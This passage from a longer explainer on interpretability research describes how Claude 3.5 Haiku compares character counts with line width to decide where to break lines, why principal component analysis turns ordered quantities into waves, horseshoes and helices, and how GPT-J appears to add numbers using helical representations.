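A count of 42 is of little use until the model compares it with the line width. The width has its own curve and sparse features, which are active on line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found the heads that make this comparison with a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The method explains a head's attention through pairs of features. In the strongest pair, a feature for "the current count is 35 to 50" on the current token matched a feature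 for "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" on the line break.

Gurnee and colleagues call these heads boundary heads. To see how one works, they trained another 150 probes for line width and compared them with the count probes. In the residual stream, each count probe is most similar to the probe for the same width, but the highest cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After they multiplied the count probes by the head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$, the highest similarity rose to about 1, and each count probe was most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width. A three-dimensional plot shows that the head's matrices bring the two curves together, with one shifted along the other. The researchers describe this as twisting the count curve.

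A circle shows what the shift achieves. Place a count of $c$ at an angle of $2c$ degrees and a width of $w$ at $2w$ degrees. If the head rotates the count by another 10 degrees, the similarity between them is

$$\cos\big(2(c + 5 - w)^\circ\big)$$

This value is 1 when five characters remain, whether the count is 45 on a 50-character line or 95 on a 100-character line, and it is 0 for a count of 50 on a 100-character line. A single rotation therefore works for every width, and the head attends strongly to the line break just before the line is full. Because the matching depends only on length, the same head can handle separators other than line breaks, such as the vertical bars in a table.

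High similarity would mean little if every head's matrices produced it, for instance by flattening all vectors into a few directions. Gurnee and colleagues tried a random head from the same layer and found almost no structure. They show only one such head, but the contrast is large. A more serious limitation is that they multiplied probe weights, not means, so typical hidden states may not match in exactly the same way.

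### Several heads and more than one dimension

One boundary head is not enough to determine the distance to the end of the line, because its output can be nearly the same at two distances. Head 0, in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two other heads in the same layer rotate the count by different amounts, so their outputs change most at other distances. Head 0's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's when 10 to 20 remain, and head 2's when 5 to 15 remain.

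Each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, and the sum of the three is a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. The heads that compute the count had already shown the same division of labour. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted there would be others. In Llama-3.1-70B, Dunefsky and colleagues later found three heads with overlapping ranges and the same alignment between curves.

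Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single dimension would not work. One concerns how a head compares the character count with the line width. If both are single numbers, a head that multiplies them gets 45 × 50 = 2,250 when five characters remain on a 50-character line, but 50 × 100 = 5,000 when fifty remain on a 100-character line. The product keeps rising with the count and has no natural threshold at the end of the line.

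This argument is limited, because a head can use more than one dimension even if the count occupies only one. If the residual stream also contains a constant, the head can form the query $(c, 1)$ and the key $(1, -w)$, whose dot product is $c - w$. This is −5 in the first case and −50 in the second, so it separates them without any rotation. But a head can't use straight lines in this way to produce a score that peaks at a chosen distance and falls on both sides.

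Their other reason, the need to keep neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors, is stronger. Once the model has rescaled its vectors to a common length, a straight line of any length covers at most 180 degrees. With 150 counts, neighbours are then at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average, and those near the ends are closer together. A curve that twists through six dimensions can be much longer than 180 degrees. The number of characters remaining matters over a much shorter range, which may be why two dimensions are enough for it.

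### Deciding whether the next word fits

With 8 characters remaining, the model should write a word of 8 characters and break the line before one of 9. Features that detect the approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the next word. Later features combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. Some are active only when that word is too long, and they make a line break more likely. Others are active when the word only just fits, and they make a break less likely.

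For the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues traced how features affect one another and the final prediction. The most influential feature was one of those for a word that is too long. Its two largest inputs were a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a boundary feature that a boundary head had activated.

To find the geometry behind this step, they averaged hidden states about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each next-token length, both from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. If we add the average for $i$ characters remaining to the average for a next token of length $j$, the sum falls on one side of a plane when the token fits ($i - j \geq 0$) and on the other side when it does not.

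If both quantities increased along the same direction, the sum would record only their total. A 9-character word with 8 characters remaining would give 17, and so would an 8-character word with 9 remaining, but only the shorter word fits. Two clearly different directions avoid this, even if they aren't perpendicular. Making them perpendicular also keeps an error in one estimate from changing the other.

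Gurnee and colleagues constructed each point in this last plot by adding two averages, so the points are not observed hidden states. The neat separation therefore assumes that the model adds the two quantities. They tested this by applying the same plane to real tokens, where it predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether a line break should follow. A randomly chosen token that should precede a line break thus scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors come from the plane, and others from the model predicting the wrong next word.

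The researchers also considered a more thorough strategy, in which the model would move the probability of every word that is too long to fit to the line break. To test for this, they removed the line breaks from a prompt and compared the predictions at the end of a line with those for the original. The predictions were quite different, so Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to work this way.

### Averages, weights and open questions

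The steps of this account rest on evidence from averages and from weights. Averages show what hidden states or head outputs are typically like on the text the researchers chose. Weights are the same for every text, so they show what a head would do with any vector.

| Step | From averages or trained probes | From the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Count curve | Layer-2 hidden states, averaged by count | None |
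| Token lengths | None | Embeddings, averaged by token length |
| Counting heads | Head outputs, averaged over prompts | OV matrices, applied to average embeddings |
| Matching count to width | Count and width probes | $W_Q$ and $W_K$, applied to the probes |
| Characters remaining | Head outputs at each distance from the end | Offset of each boundary head |
| Line-break decision | Late hidden states, averaged by characters remaining and by next-token length | None |

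The evidence is strongest where the columns agree, as they do for the boundary heads. The weights imply that each head should respond at its own distance from the end of the line, and the measured attention and outputs match. Even there, the calculation uses probes to represent the counts and widths, and the probes come from hidden states on artificially wrapped prose. The count curve and the final decision have no support from weights, so the case that the model relies on them depends on experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues altered its hidden states.

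Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the slightly different lengths of earlier lines into one width. It might take the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent ones. They did not study how the model handles documents whose width changes, or how it allows for uncertainty in its own count. Their account of the final decision works best when there is one likely next word and that word is a single token. If several words of different lengths are plausible, or if the next word takes several tokens, the model needs something more than a plane separating two sets of averages, and they could not identify what.

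## Why PCA turns an ordered quantity into waves, loops and helices

The curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B resemble curves that statisticians have found in plots of archaeological finds, plant surveys and votes in Congress. Random walks produce similar curves. These curves share a mathematical cause. If the similarity between two values depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components are waves, and plotting these waves against one another gives circles, horseshoes and shapes like a helix.

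### From inner products to waves

PCA usually starts from the covariance matrix, but it can equally start from the inner products of the points. Let each row of a matrix $M$ be one per-count mean, with the overall mean subtracted. The matrix $G = MM^{\top}$ then holds the inner product of every pair of means. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvector of $G$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, the coordinate of count $i$ on PC$k$ is

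$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\; u_k(i)$$

The four centred points from the first worked example, (4, 4), (−4, −4), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), confirm this. Their matrix $G$ has a leading eigenvalue of 64 with eigenvector $(1, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the eigenvector by 8 gives 5.66, −5.66, 0 and 0, the same coordinates as before.

The individual entries of the hidden states have dropped out of the calculation. Two models with different architectures and hidden states of different sizes would produce the same plot, apart from arbitrary signs, if their means had the same inner products. Distances are enough as well. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between means $i$ and $j$, then

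$$G_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{ij} - \bar{D}_{i} - \bar{D}_{j} + \bar{D}\right)$$

where $\bar{D}_i$ is the average of row $i$ and $\bar{D}$ is the average of the whole matrix.

Now suppose that the values lie around a circle, like the months, and that the inner product of two values depends only on the number of steps between them. We can then write $G_{ij} = g(i-j)$, where $g$ is the same in both directions. To find the eigenvectors, try a cosine wave that completes a whole number of cycles around the circle. Multiplying it by $G$ gives

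$$\sum_j g(i-j)\cos(\omega j) = \Big(\sum_d g(d)\cos(\omega d)\Big)\cos(\omega i)$$

The sine terms cancel because every step to the left has a matching step to the right. The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is a Fourier coefficient of $g$, which measures how much of that wave is in $g$. Physicists know this result from crystals and magnets. Park (2024) derives the same link between principal components and Fourier transforms for regular lattices in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*.

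Each frequency comes with a cosine and a sine that share an eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. If $g$ is a broad hump, slow waves match it best and become the first principal components. Over one full cycle, PC1 and PC2 then trace a circle once while PC3 rises and falls twice, so the loop bends like the rim of a Pringle crisp. This explains why the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B look flat in two dimensions but rise and fall along the third component.

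### Twelve points on a circle

A small example shows what happens when we keep only some of the waves. Take 12 points around a circle, and give each a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to everything else. The eigenvalue for the wave with $m$ cycles is

$$\lambda_m = 1 + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

This is 2 for zero cycles (a constant), 1.87 for one cycle, 1.5 for two, 1 for three, 0.5 for four, 0.13 for five and 0 for six. Each value for one to five cycles occurs twice, once for the cosine and once for the sine.

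Suppose the points have to fit into five dimensions. The best approximation to the similarity matrix, measured by squared error, keeps the eigenvectors with the five largest eigenvalues, which are the constant, both one-cycle waves and both two-cycle waves. Their eigenvalues sum to 8.73 out of a total of 12. The middle row of this table shows the result of adding up these five components and rescaling so that each point again has a similarity of 1 to itself.

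| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, without the constant | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

The similarity now falls more gradually, turns negative at three steps and is positive again at five. This effect is called ringing, and it appears as the outer bands in Claude 3.5 Haiku's similarity matrix. A narrow peak needs both fast and slow waves, which in the original matrix cancel exactly at every distance beyond one step. Without the fast waves, the slow ones no longer cancel, and their sum alternates in sign as the distance grows. Cutting the high frequencies from a signal with a sharp edge has the same effect.

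The bottom row shows the effect of centring, a standard step in PCA. Subtracting the overall mean removes the constant and lowers every similarity. In this example the rebound remains but stays below zero. Centring alone would turn the zeros of the original matrix into −0.2, even if all the waves were kept, so a negative similarity is weaker evidence of ringing than a return to positive values.

### Horseshoes on a line

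Character counts have two ends, so the derivation for a circle holds only approximately. A count of 1 has neighbours on only one side, unlike a count in the middle of the range. The components are still close to waves, but the ends shift their frequencies.

Statisticians found these horseshoe-shaped curves long before anyone plotted a language model's representations. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) traces the discovery to David Kendall's work around 1970 on putting archaeological finds in order. Ecologists also found the pattern repeatedly. In one survey that divided Belgium into 10-kilometre squares, the sites formed an "extraordinary horseshoe" that closely followed altitude. Psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect.

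The horseshoe appears because two sites with no species in common can't become any less similar, however far apart they are on the gradient. Neighbouring sites share most of their species, and distant sites share almost none. Measured by shared species, the ends of the gradient are therefore no further from each other than either is from many sites in between. A straight line can't reproduce those distances, so the line bends.

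Diaconis and colleagues worked out the shape for evenly spaced points whose similarity falls off exponentially with distance. If $x$ runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the first two components are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39\,(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

apart from their scale and a small constant. The first covers 0.58 of a cycle over the whole range and mostly just rises. The second covers 1.02 cycles, so it rises and falls. Plotted against each other, they trace a horseshoe.

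They used the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they voted differently, then compressed the large distances. The plot had two horseshoes, one for each party, and the order of members along them mostly agreed with outside ratings of how liberal they were. Running PCA directly on the votes gave a similar picture. The order along each horseshoe reflected real political differences, but the bend did not represent another political dimension.

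PCA can produce a horseshoe even when the components are not exact waves. Diaconis and colleagues, citing a result by Jan de Leeuw, note that for matrices of this type the first component can always be taken as increasing along the order, while the second has a single peak, and plotting any such pair against each other gives a horseshoe. In biology, *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reports wave-shaped first and second components in simulated data where each item resembled only its near neighbours in the ordering.

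### Random walks

An ordering with even less structure produces the same waves. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the coordinate of step $t$ on PC$k$ approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

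for a long walk of $n$ steps. PC1 is half a wave, PC2 is a whole wave, PC3 is one and a half, and so on.

In a space of so many dimensions, independent random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA produces waves because the distance depends only on that number. The walk itself never loops back to where it has been.

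Plotting two of these components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that oscillates both horizontally and vertically, usually at different rates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to the predicted curves.

The first three components together look like one turn of a helix, even though nothing in the walk repeats. As PC1 goes once from one end to the other, PC2 and PC3 trace a single loop at right angles to it.

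The share of variance is just as misleading. Component $k$ holds

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the total, which is 61% for PC1, 83% for the first three components together and 91% for the first six. Six components hold 95% of the variance of the per-count means in Claude 3.5 Haiku, only slightly more than in a walk with no structure at all. A smoother path would have an even larger share in its first few components, because its neighbouring steps point in similar directions.

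Smoothness alone can also produce a high linear-probe score. The half wave of PC1 is close enough to a straight line that it predicts the step number with an R² of 0.986, or 0.998 if the probe can also use PC3. A good probe score and a helix-like plot therefore do not corroborate each other, because any smooth path in many dimensions is likely to give both.

The result holds for steps from any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps vary in far more directions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, PC1 follows the drift and the other components still form waves. If a force pulls the walk back towards the origin, the waves remain but the variance spreads more evenly among them. With the strongest pull, each position is an independent random draw and no wave explains more variance than another.

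Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were interested in a different kind of plot, which follows a network's parameters during training. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with drift. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use PCA to follow a group of transformers through training in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, and cite this result as a reason for caution.

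### Phantom oscillations

The waves have also misled neuroscientists, who often run PCA on the activity of many neurons over time. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) gave the waves their name. A commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that PCA produces oscillating components when signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are slightly shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the brain oscillates. PCA on small patches of photographs also gives Fourier waves, because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness.

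The appendix of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifts. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped bump $z(t)$, but with its own strength $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$. For small shifts, neuron $i$'s response is approximately

$$a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. The shifts add a second, shaped like the slope of the bump, which is positive where the bump rises and negative where it falls. Carrying the approximation further adds a third, which resembles the slope of the slope. Together the three components look like waves of increasing frequency, even though the neurons all share a single bump shape.

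The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also shifted bumps, with much larger shifts, and none is periodic. But if the bumps had the same shape and were evenly spaced, the similarity between two counts would depend almost entirely on the distance between them, so PCA would still return waves. The features and the waves can therefore describe the same hidden states.

More specialised methods can have the same problem. Dyer and Kording point out that jPCA, a relative of PCA that looks for rotations, can find rotations in data that have none.

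### Packing many counts into few dimensions

Smoothness explains why PCA would show waves, whatever the model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues propose a reason why the model's own curve would be rippled. The model has a limited number of dimensions for character counts, and it must represent nearby counts similarly while keeping distant counts distinguishable. With 150 dimensions, any pattern of similarities between counts would be possible, but using only six requires a compromise.

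One of their toy models is a larger version of the 12-point example. It starts with vectors arranged in a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to those further away. Keeping only the top five eigenvectors of the similarity matrix produces ringing in the similarities and ripples in the curve. They call rippled representations optimal because no other set of five-dimensional vectors comes closer to the original similarities in squared error.

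The other toy model reaches a similar shape without PCA. It consists of 100 points in a closed chain on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six nearest on either side and repels all the rest. When the points settle, the similarity matrix has two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve wind more tightly and strengthens the ringing. In three dimensions, the points settle into the baseball-seam shape, although the simulation can get stuck in worse arrangements.

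The simulation shows that ripples can be in the vectors themselves. But its points form a closed loop, unlike character counts, and the researchers chose the forces. It shows what packing would produce under these assumptions, but not that training put this kind of pressure on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two toy models also differ in whether a linear map can slide the count curve along itself, as a boundary head has to do. On a circle, a rotation is enough. The Fourier version consists of several pairs of waves, and one linear map can rotate them all at once, turning a pair of frequency $\omega$ by $\omega s$ to move every value forward by $s$ steps. Generally, no linear map does this for a curve that is only tightly wound, like the one from the simulation. Gurnee and colleagues observe the sliding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its curve is closer to the Fourier version.

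The principal components match Fourier waves only approximately. The features widen as the count grows, so the similarity between two counts depends on their size as well as the distance between them. When the researchers replaced the principal components with the same number of Fourier waves, the waves explained at most 10% less variance.

### Symmetry in text statistics

Neither toy model explains where the desired similarities come from. For words such as month names, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the training text. The paper starts with word embedding models such as word2vec. These are much simpler ancestors of today's language models, and they learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other.

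Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same short window of text. Earlier work had shown that these models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors equals the entry for those two words.

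The new step is to assume a symmetry, in which the matrix entry for two months depends on the time between them and hardly at all on which months they are. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. Under this assumption, the matrix for the months has the form $g(i-j)$, so the vectors must lie on waves.

Karkada and colleagues found that for both months and historical years, the entries fall off roughly exponentially with distance. This lets them predict the whole curve from a single number $\sigma$, the distance over which the association fades. If positions run from −1 to 1, the amplitude of the $n$-th wave is proportional to

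$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

where $k_n$ is its frequency. For a cycle such as the year, $k_n = \pi n$, which gives whole numbers of waves. With $\sigma = 1$, the once-a-year wave has 3.7 times the variance of the twice-a-year wave, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle and the third dimension adds the ripple.

For an open range such as historical years, the ends shift the frequencies. The first two satisfy

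$$k_1 = \pi - \arctan(\sigma k_1), \qquad k_2 = \pi + \arctan\left(\frac{k_2}{1 + \sigma(1+\sigma)k_2^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 2$, these equations give 0.58 and 1.02 cycles over the whole range. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes found the same figures for their model of voting, because both calculations use the same exponential similarity.

The predicted curves closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of large language models. The theory also explains why linear probes can read off a year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. The same principle applies in two dimensions to places on a map. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the country.

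A matching curve is weak evidence for the theory, however, because a random walk with a pull towards the origin also has similarities that fall off exponentially, and the formula for its variances has the same form. The stronger evidence comes from the co-occurrence counts and from an experiment that changed them.

In that experiment, the researchers took the matrix for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and removed every entry for a pair of months. When they computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the altered matrix, the months still formed a circle in calendar order, so the circle doesn't depend only on how often months appear together. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) The inner products of the months' vectors also came close to the deleted entries.

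Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each seasonal word $i$ has its own time of year $t_i$, around which it becomes more frequent. Averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\left[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\right]$$

so the association between any two seasonal words depends only on the time between them. With many such words, the seasonal waves have very large eigenvalues, and deleting the 144 entries for months barely changes them. A vector with 1,000 dimensions can't reproduce every entry of the matrix, so it keeps these strong shared patterns and fills in the gap. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were no help.

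Waves are a special case. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, each with its own basic patterns in place of sines and cosines. For months, the paper recovers the circle, and the time between two months accounts for 87% of the variation in how strongly pairs of months are associated.

Their musical example has no single ordering. In 371 chorales by Bach, the association between two chords stays roughly the same if we transpose both or swap major and minor in a systematic way. This symmetry explains 82% of the variation in the chord statistics. It implies that the chord vectors should form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. The actual vectors match this prediction closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

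Spherical harmonics, the patterns in which a sphere can vibrate, are the equivalent of waves for stars and other objects in the sky. Other researchers had found that language models represent these objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the hidden states and found that the sphere was only the first set of harmonics, and that five of the seven models also had further sets. These further sets correspond to the ripple in the circle of months.

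### Whether the explanations compete

Packing, text statistics and smoothness all produce waves by making similarity depend on distance, so a plot of waves doesn't show which of them is responsible. They also explain partly different things. Text statistics could determine which similarities a model would ideally have, and the shortage of dimensions would then determine how it approximates them. The experiment with the deleted months depends on this combination, because it works only when the vectors have too few dimensions to copy the matrix.

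Smoothness is a rival explanation in a narrower sense, since anyone who takes waves as a sign of something special about the model has to rule it out first. The outer bands of the similarity matrix are more useful for this than the curve. In a long, high-dimensional random walk, the similarity between two centred positions turns negative at large distances but never becomes positive again. This is still true after PCA reduces the walk to six components, because the discarded components are too small to matter.

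In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the similarities do become positive again, even when computed from the means before any projection, so PCA can't have created those bands. They suggest that the means contain only a few waves of fairly similar strength, as they would if the model had packed a sharply peaked similarity into a small space. This favours packing over a plain random walk, but it doesn't rule out a smooth process that happened to contain only a few slow waves, which would also produce such bands.

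### From words to counts

The theory of text statistics is hard to apply to character counts. The matrix $M^*$ has a row for "January" but none for "42 characters since the last line break", because a count is not a word and the same word can appear at any count. Karkada and colleagues list the line-breaking curve among the phenomena their theory explains, but their experiments concern words for times and places.

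The theory may not extend from words to contexts. A line with 42 characters and a line with 43 usually have similar continuations, so training a model to predict the next token should tend to give them similar hidden states. If the similarity of the continuations depended only on the difference between the counts, waves would follow. That symmetry is doubtful, because whether a line break comes next depends on the characters remaining, so a difference of one character matters a great deal near the end of a line and very little in the middle. The features also widen towards high counts, which breaks the symmetry too.

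The curve also has a known mechanism that doesn't use co-occurrence between counts. Attention heads in the first two layers add up token lengths, and their outputs combine into the curve. An account based on training statistics would have to explain why training produced those heads. Such an account may better explain the small curve of token lengths, because the embedding table does hold one vector per token.

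Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't account for context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the months form a better circle with each layer. A table of word pairs can't explain that improvement, because the model computes it from the prompt.

### What counts as an artefact

The curves are real features of the data. PCA is a projection, so two means are at least as far apart in the model as they are in the plot, and may be farther. The per-count means in Claude 3.5 Haiku lie near a twisting curve, in the order of their counts, and a random walk's positions have the coordinates that PCA gives them.

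On an open range, a wave in a principal component may reflect only the ordering of the values, so it is a mistake to infer a periodic code from the wave alone. In a periodic code, values a fixed distance apart share something that the values between them do not, as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. share a position on a clock face.

The formula for random walks suggests that we can distinguish a periodic code from the effect of smoothness by changing the range of counts we plot. The formula's waves stretch to fit the range, so PC2 completes one cycle over 75 counts if we plot 75 and one cycle over 150 if we plot 150, whereas a periodic code would keep the same period. T-Tech found a turn of 155 characters on 150-character lines. That is about one turn over the whole range, which smoothness alone would produce, so it is poor evidence that the models use a period of 155.

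Some patterns reflect more than smoothness. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix under PCA. The researchers considered whether the helix could be a phantom oscillation, but gave two reasons to think the components were meaningful.

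The network still predicted well with only the first few components kept and the rest set to zero. This shows that the network can use the information in those components. It is only weak evidence for the helix, because the first components of any smooth ordered path carry most of the information about position, which is what the prediction depends on.

Their better reason is that the plot for proton numbers also separates even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness makes neighbours similar, but this split puts 50 closer to 52 than to 51. In the 12-point example, the wave that alternates between neighbours has an eigenvalue of exactly 0, the lowest. Such a pattern can reach the first two components only if the network has learned something that sets neighbours apart. One candidate is the term in the standard formula for the binding energy of a nucleus that depends on whether protons and neutrons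 can form pairs.

A decimal code for counts would have a similar effect. If a model represented the last digit of a count, 42 and 52 would share a component that 47 lacked, and a wave with a period of ten would have more variance than many slower waves. Llama-3.1-8B has features of this kind for the last digit of a year. In the plots of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the leading components vary slowly along the line, and none is a wave with a period of ten.

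## Fitting a curve: helices, splines and manifold probes

A helix is easy to see in a plot of per-count means. To test this impression, researchers fit an equation for the curve to some of the data and measure how far the curve is from the rest.

### Regression on a helix

The equation for a helix has a straight part and a circular part:

$$h(c) \approx \mathbf{k}_0 + \mathbf{k}_1 c + \mathbf{k}_2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi c}{T}\right) + \mathbf{k}_3\sin\left(\frac{2\pi c}{T}\right)$$

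Here $c$ is the count, $T$ is the period (the number of counts per turn), and each $\mathbf{k}$ is a vector with as many entries as the hidden state. Once we choose $T$, ordinary linear regression finds the four vectors, and R² gives the share of variance the curve accounts for.

A high R² is weak evidence of a helix if the period $T$ is about as long as the range of counts. A helix that makes one turn over the whole range accounts for 82% of the variance of a long random walk, nearly as much as the first three principal components. It would be much stronger evidence if the sine and cosine of a ten-turn helix accounted for a large share of the variance, because they would account for less than 1% of the walk's.

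Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the riskier kind of claim in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied numbers written in the prompt, not character counts, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99, each a single token. Llama-3.1-8B solved 98% of the 10,000 problems, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

To choose the periods, they took GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves. The fast waves that stood out had periods of 2, 5 and 10. They were wary of slow waves, but added a period of 100 because it was strong and suits decimal numbers. They also added a straight-line term, because PC1 rises almost linearly from 0 to 99. (It jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate representation.) The model for a number $a$ is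 then

$$h(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big]^{\top}$$

where regression finds the matrix $C$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix. It consists of four circles that share one straight axis, so it can bend through far more than three dimensions and does not look like a spring.

The Fourier step is sensitive to the number of values. With 361 instead of 360, the spike at period 2 disappeared. A Fourier transform of $n$ values only tests the periods $n$, $n/2$, $n/3$ and so on. With 360 values one of these is exactly 2, but with 361 the nearest is 2.006. Regression avoids this problem because the researcher can choose any period.

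### Putting the fitted helix back into the model

A good fit alone would not show that the helix contains what the model needs for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore gave the model a problem with a different first number, $a'+b$, and replaced the hidden state on $a'$ with the fitted helix's prediction for $a$. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer $a+b$. For comparison, they instead inserted the real hidden state for $a$, its top nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, or a polynomial with powers of $a$ up to the ninth. The table gives the rise in score at the best layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

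| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Nine PCs | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

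For addition and subtraction, the helix comes closest to the real hidden state. The comparison with PCA is the most informative, since PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance regardless of what they encode. The polynomial was unlikely to do well because a ninth-degree polynomial has at most eight turning points, while a wave of period 10 has about twenty between 0 and 99. Its low score shows that fast waves matter, but it doesn't show that they have to form exact circles.

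PCA beats the helix on three of the other tasks, so the hidden states must contain something useful about numbers that the helix leaves out.

The researchers also checked whether the equation was flexible enough to fit anything. When they paired the numbers with hidden states at random, the fitted helix had no useful effect. When they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, the helix still beat PCA. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state.

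GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A model that relied only on a linear scale would mostly miss by one or two.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation. If $a$ and $b$ are angles on a dial, turning the dial by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the angle for $a+b$. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum. They could not isolate the calculation that performs the rotation, but they tested the simpler alternative of fitting a straight line to the hidden states and adding positions along it. The line fit with an R² of 0.997, but for sums up to 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

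### Digits and character counts

The decimal system explains the periods. A wave of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so 2, 42 and 92 share a position that corresponds to their last digit. The last digit of a sum also depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, as *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) notes. Periods of 2 and 5 add no information about the last digit, but they place neighbouring numbers farther apart. The numbers 42 and 43 are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, 72 degrees apart with a period of 5, and opposite each other with a period of 2.

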